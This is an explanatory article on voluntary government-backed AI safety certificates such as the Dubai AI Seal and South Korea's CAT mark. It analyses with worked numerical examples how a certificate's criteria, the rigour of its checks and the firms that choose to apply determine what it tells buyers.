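# Voluntary government-backed AI safety certificates: what they tell buyers and how the strictness of the criteria changes it

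## What a voluntary, government-backed AI certificate is

An artificial intelligence (AI) certificate is a public statement that a developer, or a system it has built, meets a set of published criteria. The holder may display it, usually as a seal, label or mark. It is voluntary when the developer may sell without it, and government-backed when a public authority runs the scheme, funds it, recognizes it or gives it legal weight. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) describes its purpose as giving outsiders information about a firm's inner workings that they cannot get themselves.

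George Akerlof's economics paper *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains why that information matters. Its example is second-hand cars, where the seller knows whether a car is a "lemon" (a bad one) and the buyer does not. The same reasoning applies to AI, as some invented figures show. Suppose that half the firms selling a chatbot for hospital patients test it carefully and spend $80,000 per customer, while the other half skip the testing and spend $30,000. A hospital would pay $100,000 for a careful firm's chatbot and $40,000 for a careless firm's. It cannot tell them apart, so it offers at most the average, $70,000. At that price the careless firm makes $40,000 on each sale and the careful firm loses $10,000. The careful firm stops testing or leaves the market, hospitals learn to expect the worse product, and the price drops to $40,000. The hospital and the careful firm would both have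 gained from a sale at $90,000, and a mark that reliably showed which firms had done the testing could make that sale possible.

A buyer can judge in an afternoon whether a chatbot writes fluently, without a certificate, but safety is harder to judge. Cihon and colleagues distinguish "credence attributes" from "Potemkin attributes". Outsiders can detect credence attributes, such as bias or security against rare attacks, only as a pattern over many observations, and a single hospital will rarely have enough cases to see one. Outsiders have no way to detect Potemkin attributes, such as how thoroughly the developer tested the system before release.

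In a poll of 1,009 people in Germany, 73% said voluntary certificates and seals from independent bodies were important, and only 6% trusted manufacturers most to carry out safety checks (mobiFlip, *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*). The poll came from TÜV, a group of German testing organisations that sell such checks, and it did not show what anyone would pay for a certified product.

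### The parties, and one application from start to finish

The *scheme owner* sets the criteria and grants or withdraws the certificate. The *applicant* is the firm that wants the certificate. The *assessor* checks the applicant against the criteria, and may be a government office, a private auditor or the applicant itself. Self-assessment creates a conflict of interest, which spot audits and legal liability can reduce. The *audience* is anyone who relies on the result, such as buyers, regulators and insurers.

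Many schemes add an *accreditor*, which officially recognises an assessor as competent and independent. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report by a working group of academics, auditors and companies, gives the United Kingdom Accreditation Service and the Standards Council of Canada as examples. Accreditation covers only the assessor, so an accredited auditor can still pass a bad chatbot.

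Suppose one of the careful chatbot firms applies for a certificate. The scheme owner has published its criteria. For example, the chatbot must hand the patient over to a nurse in at least 99 of 100 test conversations that describe an emergency, and the firm must log and investigate every failure. The firm signs an agreement on how it may use the mark and sends in its records. The assessor reads them and, in a more thorough scheme, visits the firm or runs its own tests. The scheme owner then grants or refuses the certificate based on the assessor's findings. It may wrongly refuse a chatbot that meets the criteria or certify one that does not. The second error is a *false pass*.

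Once the scheme owner grants a certificate, it enters the chatbot in a public register, and the firm puts the mark on its website and in its bids. The certificate lasts for a fixed term, during which the assessor may make spot checks. The firm has to apply again when the term ends or if it changes the chatbot substantially. If a spot check goes badly, the scheme owner withdraws the certificate, removes the entry from the register and tells the firm to take the mark down. Real schemes often leave out some of these steps. Cihon and colleagues conclude from research on older certificates that two of them improve accuracy: repeating the assessment, so that the information stays current, and having assessors gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents.

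A British scheme outside AI works in much the same order. The government published a trust framework for digital identity services, the companies that confirm online who someone is. Five of these companies were the first to be certified against version 1.0, as Biometric Update reported in *UK Trust Mark awarded to first five DVS providers*. They are listed on an official register and may display a government mark called CertifID.

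### What government backing can consist of

The simplest form of government backing is owning the scheme. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes the criteria for Energy Star, the energy-efficiency label on American appliances, and Dubai's government has its own AI Seal. A lighter form is funding or encouraging schemes that others run. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) from DSIT, then the British technology ministry, considers how government might support a private market in outside checks on AI systems.

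A government can also approve assessors and let them judge each AI system. In June 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would require the largest AI developers to obtain audits from designated "independent verification organizations", according to a Mondaq summary of US policy that summer. The audits in the draft are compulsory, but a government could designate assessors for a voluntary certificate in the same way. Buyers would then be wrong to read the certificate as the government's judgement of the AI system, because the government would have vouched only for the assessor's competence.

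Finally, a government can attach benefits to a certificate, whether or not it owns the certificate. Dubai's seal is free and gives companies access to government contracts, as Nayeem explained in *Is your Dubai AI business certified?*. In Britain, new licensing conditions let drinkers prove their age in a pub with a digital identity only if a certified provider supplies it. The *Market Development* chapter (2024) of a report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, raised the possibility that legislators could create a "safe harbor" for certified AI systems, meaning protection from some legal liability. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group thought government purchasing especially important, because assessors and developers will not invest in certification until they expect demand for it. Such benefits also make a certificate less voluntary, because a firm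 that depends on public contracts has little choice about getting a seal that those contracts require.

### What a certificate is not

A licence is a permission a firm needs before it may sell. In another chapter of *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), NTIA treated mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing and judged it impractical for all AI systems. Some respondents to its consultation, including OpenAI, favoured licensing for the most capable future models, while others feared that licences would protect established companies from new competitors. A licence that every seller must hold sets a minimum standard for the whole market but cannot help a buyer choose between sellers, whereas a voluntary certificate can, because some sellers lack it.

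A technical standard is a document that any firm can claim to follow. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. A firm gets a certificate only after someone has checked its claim and put their name to the result.

An audit report sets out good and bad findings, often at length and for few readers, and need not include an overall pass or fail. A certificate based on the same work shows only that the criteria were met. An audit can lead to a certificate, but a law may require only the audit. Illinois's S.B. 315, passed in 2026, requires annual third-party audits of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

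A rating places something on a scale, and a certificate can be based on a rating. Energy Star, for example, scores commercial buildings from 1 to 100, and a building qualifies for the label if it scores at least 75, meaning it is more efficient than at least 75% of similar buildings. The score is the rating, and 75 is the *threshold*, the level of quality at which an applicant qualifies. Someone who sees only the label cannot tell a building that scored 76 from one that scored 98.

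A company's own pledge is a promise about what it will do, and the company can make it before anyone has checked anything. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to oversee the controls, an outside auditor and a supervisory board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. At a meeting in December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Such a pledge can still have some legal force. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes the argument that the Federal Trade Commission could punish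 a company for breaking a public promise. It adds that each company chooses its own auditor, who needs no government licence.

Voluntary government testing before release is the easiest of these to confuse with a certificate, because a public authority does examine the system. The United States set up such a review with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' capabilities in cyber operations and use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), none of these provisions authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance.

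The order provides for no mark and no public result. The benchmark measures a model's capacity for harm in one field, not how well the developer has guarded against that harm. The government finished the detailed framework by early August and has kept it confidential, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and neither side has to publish results or even say that a review took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". A hospital can conclude from this that OpenAI gave the government access, but it can't tell what the tests were or how Astra performed.

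Earlier agreements gave NIST, the US standards institute, access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI but also did not provide for public transparency about the testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the new arrangement a de facto licensing system. If that is right, developers are less free to opt out than the order suggests, but buyers still have no more information than before.

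### Three meanings of "strict"

People call a certificate strict when its criteria are demanding, when its checks are thorough, or when it covers a great deal. A scheme owner can be strict on one of these and lax on another. *Stringency* here means how high the threshold is. For the hospital chatbot, requiring 99 correct handovers in 100 is more stringent than requiring 90. *Rigour* means how reliably the check separates applicants that meet the criteria from those that do not, so an assessor who runs the test conversations is more rigorous than one who accepts the firm's own log of them. Cihon and colleagues use "stringency" to mean the depth of the assessment, which is rigour in the sense used here.

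A certificate's *scope* is what it certifies, which may be the firm, its process for managing risk, an AI model, or the product that a customer uses. A badly designed chatbot can be built on a good language model, and a firm with excellent procedures can still release a faulty product.

Assessments from the same body can differ in scope. The British Standards Institution (BSI) certifies organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, and in October 2026 it added new assessments, which Biometric Update described in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. One examines how a developer identifies and controls the risks of a particular AI product, and passing it earns a certificate and the BSI Mark of Trust. Another measures how a finished application built on a language model performs, including how often it answers correctly and whether it produces toxic text,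 and the customer receives a report evaluating the results. The Mark of Trust therefore doesn't show that anyone has measured how often the product makes errors.

TÜV's certificates, due in 2027, also differ in rigour. One covers basic quality and safety requirements for lower-risk systems. Another covers the risks of a particular use, assessed through documents and site visits. A third adds tests of the system itself, for example of how it handles unexpected input.

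Certificates for management processes can still be useful. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, in which certified firms were more likely to have the required practices, and firms with those practices had better environmental performance. These are correlations from another field, and they may partly reflect which firms chose to apply. Cihon and colleagues also warn that a scheme can enforce its criteria properly without achieving what its designers wanted. They call this "means-ends decoupling", and neither a higher threshold nor a better check will fix it.

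### Energy Star, the usual model

Proposals for AI certificates often start from Energy Star, which the EPA runs with the US Department of Energy. NTIA offered it as an example for AI, together with LEED, a private scheme that grades green buildings from "certified" up to "platinum". Energy Star is voluntary, but a manufacturer that wants the label must sign an agreement with the EPA and have an outside body certify each product against energy-performance requirements. The EPA's *ENERGY STAR Certification* lists more than 20 certification bodies and more than 500 recognised laboratories, for tens of thousands of product models. Each year the EPA also has some products tested after they reach the market, and it sends auditors into shops to check how retailers use the label. Energy Star has an advantage over any AI scheme because a laboratory can measure a refrigerator's electricity use and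 compare it with that of every other refrigerator. For AI, Cihon and colleagues wrote in 2021 that methods for verifying fairness, transparency, safety and security were still being developed.

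## What governments' AI seals and certificates attest today

Dubai and South Korea both have government-backed AI certificates. Dubai certifies companies. Korea's main scheme has given the same mark to a language model and to a provincial government's management of its AI use. A hospital could not learn from any of these certificates how often a particular chatbot fails to hand an emergency over to a nurse.

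### The Dubai AI Seal

The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DCAI), part of the government's Dubai Future Foundation, launched the Dubai AI Seal in January 2025. Technology companies with a Dubai licence can apply for free if they sell AI products or services, as can companies that build AI into other things they sell. According to DCAI's *Dubai AI Seal*, companies submit their information online, DCAI staff classify them by their AI business activities, and approved companies receive a seal with a tier and a serial number. Anyone can look up the serial number on the scheme's website to confirm that the company is an AI supplier.

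One successful applicant, the technology company Omnix International, said it had supplied project information, client references, technical architecture details and documented business results. An assessor can learn a lot from these records, including whether the projects exist, but DCAI's outline of the process doesn't include any test of the applicant's AI systems.

The six tiers, which run from E (the lowest) through D, C, B and A to S, reflect how much a company contributes to Dubai's AI economy. Salim defined them this way in the *Khaleej Times* when the scheme opened, as does DCAI's page. Nayeem's more recent guide also lists six tiers.

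The published lists of criteria differ. Salim gave four: what the company does, how many AI specialists it employs, its current and future projects, and its partnerships with government and business. In October 2025 the Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Finance Calls on Government Entities to Contract AI-Certified Suppliers* referred to "six key areas" but named only the same four. A separate DCAI document, also called *Dubai AI Seal*, lists five criteria, which include the maturity and impact of existing projects and, unlike the other lists, "data security, transparency, and accountability standards".

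Only that last criterion bears directly on safety. DCAI names no standard that a company must meet and does not explain how much the criterion counts towards the tier. It is also unclear whether DCAI added the criterion after the launch or the earlier lists left it out. If DCAI added it, the companies certified in the first months may never have had to meet it, because the published process has no expiry date or repeat assessment.

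In a hypothetical case, a Dubai hospital is choosing between chatbots from two companies that both hold the seal. The first company has 300 AI engineers, several government contracts and a large office in the city, and its chatbot hands over 90 of 100 test emergencies to a nurse. The second has 12 staff and one customer, and its chatbot hands over 99. On the published criteria, the first could well be in Tier A or S and the second in Tier D or E. DCAI would have graded both correctly, because the tiers measure a company's economic weight rather than the quality of its product. A hospital that took the tier for a safety grade would buy the chatbot that misses ten emergencies in 100 instead of the one that misses one.

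A high tier may be at least weak evidence of safety, because a large company has more money for testing and more to lose from a scandal. But that is a guess about large companies in general, and the hospital could make it from the seller's size without looking at the seal.

The seal is better suited to addressing "AI washing", which means selling something as AI when it is not. The National's *Dubai Finance Department urges government agencies to use companies with AI seals* (2025) gives the example of a US start-up founder who, prosecutors alleged, marketed a shopping app as advanced AI when workers in the Philippines and Romania were doing the job. Client references and details of the technical architecture are reasonable evidence that a company's AI is real, and DCAI states that only businesses which genuinely provide AI technology receive the seal. A buyer can therefore learn something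 about an unfamiliar company from its serial number. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, told The National that the idea was right but warned that certification could become "a box-ticking exercise".

#### How holders and officials describe the seal

Many people who promote the seal describe it as a mark of ethics or security. X0PA AI (2026), a Singapore company that sells recruitment software, announced in a press release that it had received the seal at Tier E. It claimed that companies with the seal had demonstrated advanced security protocols, transparent algorithmic decisions and an ethical framework for development. X0PA AI may have all of these, but Tier E is the lowest of the six tiers, and the published criteria do not mention algorithmic decisions or ethical frameworks. An employer who wants to know whether the software treats job applicants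 fairly would need other evidence.

Some of the first holders made similar claims in the Dubai Media Office's *'Dubai AI Seal' Sets Industry Standard for Trusted AI*, though executives whose companies had just received the award could be expected to praise it. Bahman Kazemian of InnovaSense called the seal "the gold standard for ethical and human-centric AI". IBM and the Emirati telecoms group e&, both among the first companies in Tier S, linked their awards to responsible or ethical AI.

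Officials have also encouraged buyers to read the seal as a judgment of product quality. When Dubai's Department of Finance urged government bodies to give AI contracts only to companies that hold the seal, its director general, Abdulrahman Saleh Al Saleh, said that requiring it showed the government's dedication to "the quality and reliability of technical solutions". Baker McKenzie's *United Arab Emirates* described the seal as a way for companies to obtain approval of their AI solutions, although DCAI classifies the company and not each product.

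#### Applicants, holders and refusals

By the Media Office's 2025 announcement, DCAI had received 325 applications from companies that represented 77 international offices. The announcement named nine seal holders but did not give the total number of holders or rejected applicants. Middle East AI News' *325 companies apply for Dubai AI Seal* (2025) also reported the number of applications but not the number of awards.

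Without the number of awards, a buyer can't tell how selective the seal is. It would be much more selective if DCAI had approved 100 of the 325 applicants than if it had approved 320. Even 320 approvals wouldn't prove the seal useless, since companies with no real AI might have decided not to apply. A buyer would need to know which companies didn't apply as well as which were rejected.

DCAI's outline of the process ends when the company receives its seal. It describes no spot checks or procedure for withdrawing a seal, and the public accounts of the scheme mention no withdrawals. A buyer can use the serial number to check that the award is real, but not whether anyone has reviewed the company since.

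### South Korea's CAT certification

The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a Korean standards and testing body, awards the Certification of AI Trustworthiness (CAT). *KTCorporation Obtains Reliability Certification for Super-Large AI 'Mideum K 2.5 Pro'* (Yun, 2026) describes CAT as a private, self-regulatory scheme. TTA both owns the scheme and assesses applicants.

The government's support comes partly through the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) calls it the world's first fully implemented set of AI rules to apply across all sectors. Article 30 is headed "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", while the next two articles are headed "Obligation", one for transparency and one for safety (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). Under the Act, the science minister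 *may* support organisations that seek certification voluntarily (Chambers, *A Blueprint for AI Governance*). TTA, not the minister, decides who gets a CAT certificate, so the CAT mark does not show that the ministry has examined the holder's system.

#### One mark for a model and for a province

KT, a large Korean telecoms company, announced in July 2026 that its language model Mideum K 2.5 Pro had received CAT 2.0. The model has 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. KT sells it only to businesses, for uses such as customer service and office automation. An earlier model in the series, Mideum K 2.0 Base, already had a certificate. Yun reports that this was the first time in Korea that successive models from one series had passed.

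KT needed a new certificate for the new model, which is a strength of the scheme. Language models can change a lot between versions, so a certificate for one version is poor evidence about the next. Under the Dubai seal, by contrast, a company can replace its main product and keep the same letter.

The same announcement could still mislead a buyer about what TTA checked. It reported that Mideum K 2.5 Pro had beaten comparable models on one index of AI performance and had completed about 87% of the tasks in Tau-Square, which tests whether a model can operate real systems to do a job. Yun's article concludes from the second result that the model is accurate and stable, but it does not connect either benchmark score to the certificate or give the model's results on any CAT criterion. The model also failed about one Tau-Square task in eight. A bank that wants to use the model for customer service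 would want to know which tasks it failed, and the bank can't find that out from the score or the certificate.

In 2026 TTA also awarded a CAT certificate to an organisation, Gyeonggi province, for its "AI governance" system, the first certificate in that category. DigitalToday reported that TTA used ISO/IEC 38507:2022, an international standard on how organisations adopt and use AI, and assessed decision-making, data use, organisational culture and values, compliance with regulations, and risk management. In Gyeonggi's system the governor has final responsibility, a committee reviews and advises, an AI bureau coordinates, and individual offices put AI to use.

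These arrangements matter because an official who is clearly responsible for a faulty system is more likely to get it fixed. But a province could have all of them and still buy a chatbot that gives residents wrong advice about their benefits. A resident who sees the CAT mark on the province's website would need to know that it covers how the province manages AI, whereas the same letters on KT's certificate cover a model.

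The KT and Gyeonggi reports mention no tiers, fee or pass mark. They also don't say how many applicants TTA has refused or whether it has ever withdrawn a certificate. Each report names a holder, but without some idea of who fails, an outsider can learn little from Gyeonggi's award about how hard the test is.

#### A scheme still taking shape

TTA has also started offering certificates outside CAT. The journalist 홍 (Hong, 2026) reported in *TTA, 제조 특화 AX 인증 서비스 시행* that it began certifying AI for manufacturing in August 2026, from building the data to running the finished system. TTA also assesses applicants for CertifAIEd, an AI ethics mark owned by the standards arm of IEEE, the international engineers' association. ZDNet Korea's *TTA, IEEE SA와 협력...글로벌 수준 AI 윤리 평가 역량 확보* reported that 12 TTA staff had qualified as CertifAIEd assessors by May 2024, more than at any other Korean institution.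 TTA hopes the mark will help Korean firms sell in North America. A foreign buyer might therefore see TTA's name beside three marks, each with different criteria.

The AI Reliability Alliance, a government-promoted body of companies, universities and research institutes, held its first general meeting in April 2026. ZDNet Korea's *'AI 신뢰성 얼라이언스' 첫 총회…"글로벌 표준 연계 목표* reported that CAT is central to its plans. Choi Kyung-jin, the law professor who chairs its policy group, said the group would settle certification guidelines by the end of the year and begin work on designating assessors and setting quality control rules. The certification group plans to train professional assessors and run a pilot for "high-impact AI", the Basic Act's category for systems that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights.

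The pilot could be more useful to the hospital than the current certificates. The category includes AI in health care services, medical devices, hiring and loan decisions, according to the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). A certificate for one of these uses could cover the finished product where people depend on it. That will depend on guidelines that the alliance had not finished in April. If the guidelines require only documents about risk management, the hospital will learn roughly what it can learn now about Gyeonggi. If they require tests of the system in use, the hospital could learn how often the chatbot misses an emergency.

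KT and Gyeonggi qualified under TTA's present criteria, and the new guidelines may be stricter, looser or different in other ways. Unless TTA marks its certificates with the version of the criteria, as it did with "2.0" for KT, a buyer in 2028 may not know which version a holder met.

### How long a government's name lasts

A government can withdraw its support from a certificate, even one that works well. In May 2025, EPA managers told staff that they planned to end the 33-year-old Energy Star label. The label was still in use in 2026, but manufacturers and buyers had learned that an agency could consider dropping one of the country's best-known labels for reasons unrelated to how well it measured energy efficiency.

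The US Cyber Trust Mark was meant to be a voluntary label for the security of internet-connected home devices, such as cameras and baby monitors. The Federal Communications Commission approved the scheme in March 2024, and the White House launched it in January 2025. The commission had chosen the testing company UL Solutions to lead the work, but under a new chairman it opened an investigation into the company's ties to China. UL Solutions gave up the role in December 2025. Manufacturers could not yet use the label, even on devices designed to meet the criteria.

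Dubai's seal depends on its government more than Korea's CAT does. DCAI is part of the government and does the assessing itself, so nobody else could renew a seal if Dubai closed the scheme. TTA owns the CAT certificate and could go on awarding it without the ministry. Korean law allows the minister to support certification but doesn't require it, so that support could end without any change to the CAT mark buyers see.

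## How much a certificate tells a buyer

The *informational value* of a certificate is how much an informed buyer should change their estimate of a system's quality after learning whether it has the certificate. An informed buyer knows the criteria, the share of the market that meets them and how often the check gives the wrong result. No outsider knows all of this about the Dubai or Korean schemes, so the figures below are invented.

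Suppose 100 chatbots for hospital patients apply for a certificate, and 30 of them meet the criteria. The check passes 90% of those 30, which is 27, and wrongly passes 20% of the other 70, which is 14. The scheme owner therefore grants 41 certificates, 27 of them to chatbots that meet the criteria.

### The chance that a holder meets the criteria

The simplest measure is the *deserved share*, the proportion of holders that really meet the criteria. Here it is 27 out of 41, or 66%. It is tempting to take the 90% pass rate for the answer, but that is the chance that a good chatbot gets a certificate. The hospital wants the chance that a chatbot with a certificate is good. Bayes' rule gets from one to the other:

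(0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.27 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 66%

The numerator is the share of all chatbots that are good and pass, and the denominator is the share that pass. Before seeing the certificate, the hospital should have put the chance that the chatbot is good at 30%. The certificate more than doubles that chance, but a third of certified chatbots are still false passes.

Reducing false passes raises the share of certificate holders who deserve it far more than reducing wrongful refusals does. If the check passed only 5% of the chatbots that fall short, it would let through 3.5 of them on average, and about 89% of holders would deserve the certificate. If it kept the 20% error but never refused a good chatbot, the share would rise only to 68%. False passes matter even more when good products are rare. With only 5 good chatbots in the 100, the original check would certify 4.5 of them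 and 19 others, so fewer than one holder in five would deserve the certificate. Cihon and colleagues add that false passes let a firm seek the certificate without changing what it does.

### What the certificate adds about quality

The deserved share has a serious flaw as a measure of information. If the criteria were so easy that every chatbot met them, every holder would deserve its certificate, but the hospital would learn nothing from it. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of the news in some decision that somebody might face. The deserved share fails this test, because learning that a product has met criteria that all products meet cannot improve any decision.

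Two other measures need a scale of quality that doesn't change with the criteria. Suppose the 100 chatbots have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. The 30 that meet the criteria score above 70 and average 85, while the rest average 35. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the check is equally likely to pass any chatbot that falls short, although a real check would probably wrongly pass near misses more often.

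The *quality gap* is the average score of holders minus that of non-holders. False passes lower the average of the 41 holders from 85 to 68. The 59 non-holders average 38, so the gap is 30 points. A hospital that would have guessed 50 for any chatbot should guess 68 for one with the certificate and 38 for one without.

The *share explained* is the proportion of all the variation in quality that the certificate accounts for. It also takes into account how many products fall on each side. Without a certificate, the hospital guesses 50 every time, and its average squared error is 833. When it guesses 68 for certified products and 38 for the rest, the error falls to 610, so the certificate explains 27% of the variation. A check that never erred would explain 63%. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014), an economic study of why so many labels are simply pass or fail, uses the same squared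 error in its examples to judge how well a certifier informs the public.

### When the scheme owner eases the criteria

Now suppose the scheme owner lowers the threshold from 70 to 40, so that 60 chatbots meet the criteria. The check is the same as at the start, so it passes 54 of those 60 and 8 of the other 40. That makes 62 certificate holders, of which 54 (87%) meet the criteria.

The check has not improved, since it is still 4.5 times as likely to pass a chatbot that meets the criteria as one that doesn't. Yet the scheme owner could truthfully announce that the proportion of undeserved certificates had fallen from a third to an eighth. That proportion fell because more chatbots met the criteria to begin with. A certificate used to raise the hospital's estimate of the chance that a chatbot meets the criteria from 30% to 66%, and now raises it from 60% to 87%.

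A hospital that needs a chatbot scoring above 70 is worse off. The holders still include 27 such chatbots, but there are now 62 holders, so the chance that any one of them is good enough has dropped from 66% to 44%. The certificate is now more often true, but it is less informative for that hospital.

A hospital with no particular score in mind might see it differently. The average holder now scores 64 instead of 68, so the hospital learns less when a chatbot has the certificate. It learns more when a chatbot lacks one, because the average non-holder's score has dropped from 38 to 28. The quality gap and the share explained both rise. They fall only if the scheme owner eases the criteria further, as the last row shows.

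| Chatbots that meet the criteria | False-pass rate | Certificates granted | Deserved share | Average holder | Average non-holder | Quality gap | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20% | 41 | 66% | 68 | 38 | 30 | 27% |
| 30 | 5% | 30.5 | 89% | 79 | 37 | 42 | 45% |
| 60 | 20% | 62 | 87% | 64 | 28 | 36 | 36% |
| 90 | 20% | 83 | 98% | 54 | 31 | 22 | 8% |

When 90 chatbots meet the criteria, 98% of certificate holders deserve the certificate, but a buyer learns almost nothing from it. A scheme owner that reports only the share of holders that deserve it could therefore ease its criteria every year and publish a better figure each time.

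### What a buyer can learn from a missing certificate

In the original example, only 3 of the 59 chatbots without a certificate (5%) meet the criteria, so the hospital could cross all 59 off its list and lose very little. That works only because all 100 applied. If a random half apply, 66% of the holders still meet the criteria, but so do 21% of the non-holders, which isn't far below the 30% the hospital would have assumed without certificates.

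A firm that expects to pass has more reason to apply than one that expects to fail, so a buyer can learn something from whether a firm applies. *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) compares markets where the seller requests the check with markets where the buyer does. When a seller decides against a check, the buyer can suspect that the seller has something to hide, whereas a buyer's decision against one reveals nothing about quality. In the paper's model, with two levels of quality and an honest certifier, only the high-quality seller applies, and buyers end up fully informed.

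Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom took this reasoning further in separate papers in 1981. Suppose that five chatbots score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, that hospitals pay $1,000 per point, and that each seller can prove its score. If all five sellers keep quiet, hospitals offer $50,000, the price of an average chatbot. The sellers of the 90 and the 70 can get more by publishing their scores, so they do. The remaining three average 30, so hospitals now offer $30,000 for a chatbot without a published score, and the seller of the 50 does better by publishing. The last two average 20, so the seller of the 30 publishes too. Only the seller of the 10 still keeps quiet, and hospitals can infer that its chatbot is the worst. Economists call this *unravelling*. If it worked for AI safety, a government would only need to offer an honest check, and every developer except the worst would come forward.

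Each step of the unravelling depends on an assumption. Every seller must know its own score and be able to prove it, or the seller with a 50 could not distinguish itself from those with a 30 and a 10. Proof must be free, or the seller with a 30 might decide that the extra money wasn't worth the trouble. Hospitals must know that every seller has proof, or the seller with a 10 could pretend that it had never run the test. They must also notice when a seller stays silent and consider why. And everyone must agree that a higher score is better. In practice, so many sellers stay silent that Dranove and Jin (2010) start their review of the field, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, by asking why unravelling fails to happen.

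#### When applying is costly

Harbaugh and Rasmusen work out how the cost of applying affects which firms seek a certificate. Quality is again spread evenly, and the certifier publishes exact scores. If applying costs a firm as much as 20 points of quality are worth, firms below 40 don't apply. A firm at exactly 40 would gain nothing by applying, because it would be left with 20 after the cost, and buyers already expect an average quality of 20 from firms that don't apply. In general, the cut-off is twice the cost. Since a firm that doesn't apply could be anywhere between 0 and 40, buyers can no longer assume it has the lowest quality.

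A certifier that only wants to inform the public can have a reason to publish less than it knows, because coarser grades can attract more applicants. By Harbaugh and Rasmusen's formulas, if applying costs the equivalent of 40 points, exact scores attract only firms above 80 and explain 49% of the variation among firms. A pass/fail mark with its threshold at 50 attracts the whole upper half, because a firm at 55 gets to share a label with firms at 95, and it explains 75%. Giving a plain pass to the middle and exact scores to the top explains 87%. Among the real labels in rich countries that Harbaugh and Rasmusen examined, only five of the 174 voluntary ones gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five compulsory ones gave fine or exact grades. For household appliances, the American government has both the voluntary Energy Star and a compulsory label, EnergyGuide, that gives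 the energy use itself.

The fee may matter less to an AI developer than the risk of exposing its system's weaknesses. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), a Digital Trust Council paper that makes the case for independent certification, argues that a firm that documents its system's limitations shows regulators, plaintiffs and competitors where it is weak, while a rival that says little avoids this exposure. The firm earns only limited trust in return, because nobody has verified its disclosures. This is an argument rather than a measured effect, but if it is right, a careful developer may have as good a reason as a careless one to stay silent. A certificate that shows only a pass would expose less than a full report, although the assessor would still see everything.

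#### When the scheme is little known

To a buyer, a developer that has never heard of a scheme looks the same as one that would fail it. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, trace the theory of this to Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988), in which buyers cannot tell whether a seller has any evidence to show. Sellers with bad results can then withhold them and look like sellers with no results. If half the sellers have never run the test and scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 100, every seller with a result below about 41 does best to withhold it. The average score among silent sellers, tested or not, is also about 41, much closer to the market average of 50 than to zero.

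The meaning of a missing certificate depends on how common the certificate is. Asseyer and Weksler put Energy Star's share of the American dishwasher market at 96%, so a shopper who finds a dishwasher without the label has good reason to wonder why. Nobody has published how many companies could have applied for the Dubai AI Seal, so a hospital would be unwise to hold the lack of it against a foreign developer.

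The highest-quality sellers may also choose not to advertise their quality. *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) describes research finding that restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings tend not to display them, while those with somewhat lower ratings do so to stand out from the ones below. A famous AI developer might likewise skip a government certificate that its smaller rivals seek.

#### When applicants can hide a failed attempt

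Most registers list certificate holders but not failed applicants. If every firm knew its own quality, this wouldn't matter much, because a firm that was going to fail wouldn't pay to apply. Harbaugh and Rasmusen assume that firms do know, but they note that in Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) revealing failed attempts can be important because firms are unsure of their own quality. Many AI developers are probably unsure too, since some of a model's failures only show up after thousands of conversations.

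When nobody publishes refusals, a weak applicant can also keep trying. Suppose each chatbot may apply up to three times and the check's errors are independent between attempts. A chatbot that falls short then has a 49% chance of passing, up from 20% with one attempt. Nearly all the good chatbots pass, but the share of certificates that are deserved falls from 66% to 47%, even though the criteria and the check are the same. A scheme owner could prevent this by publishing every refusal, but that might deter applicants.

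Sellers have some influence over a test when they can choose which one to take and whether to show the result. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) find that simple pass/fail tests are then likely to dominate the market, and that a planner could give buyers better information by raising the standard.

### What a profit-seeking certifier chooses to reveal

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier that has no competitors and wants to make money, rather than to inform buyers as assumed so far. Only sellers know their own quality at first, but the certifier can find it out. It announces in advance what it will reveal and what it will charge. In a range of such markets, its best choice is to reveal only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still take a large share of the gains from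 trade.

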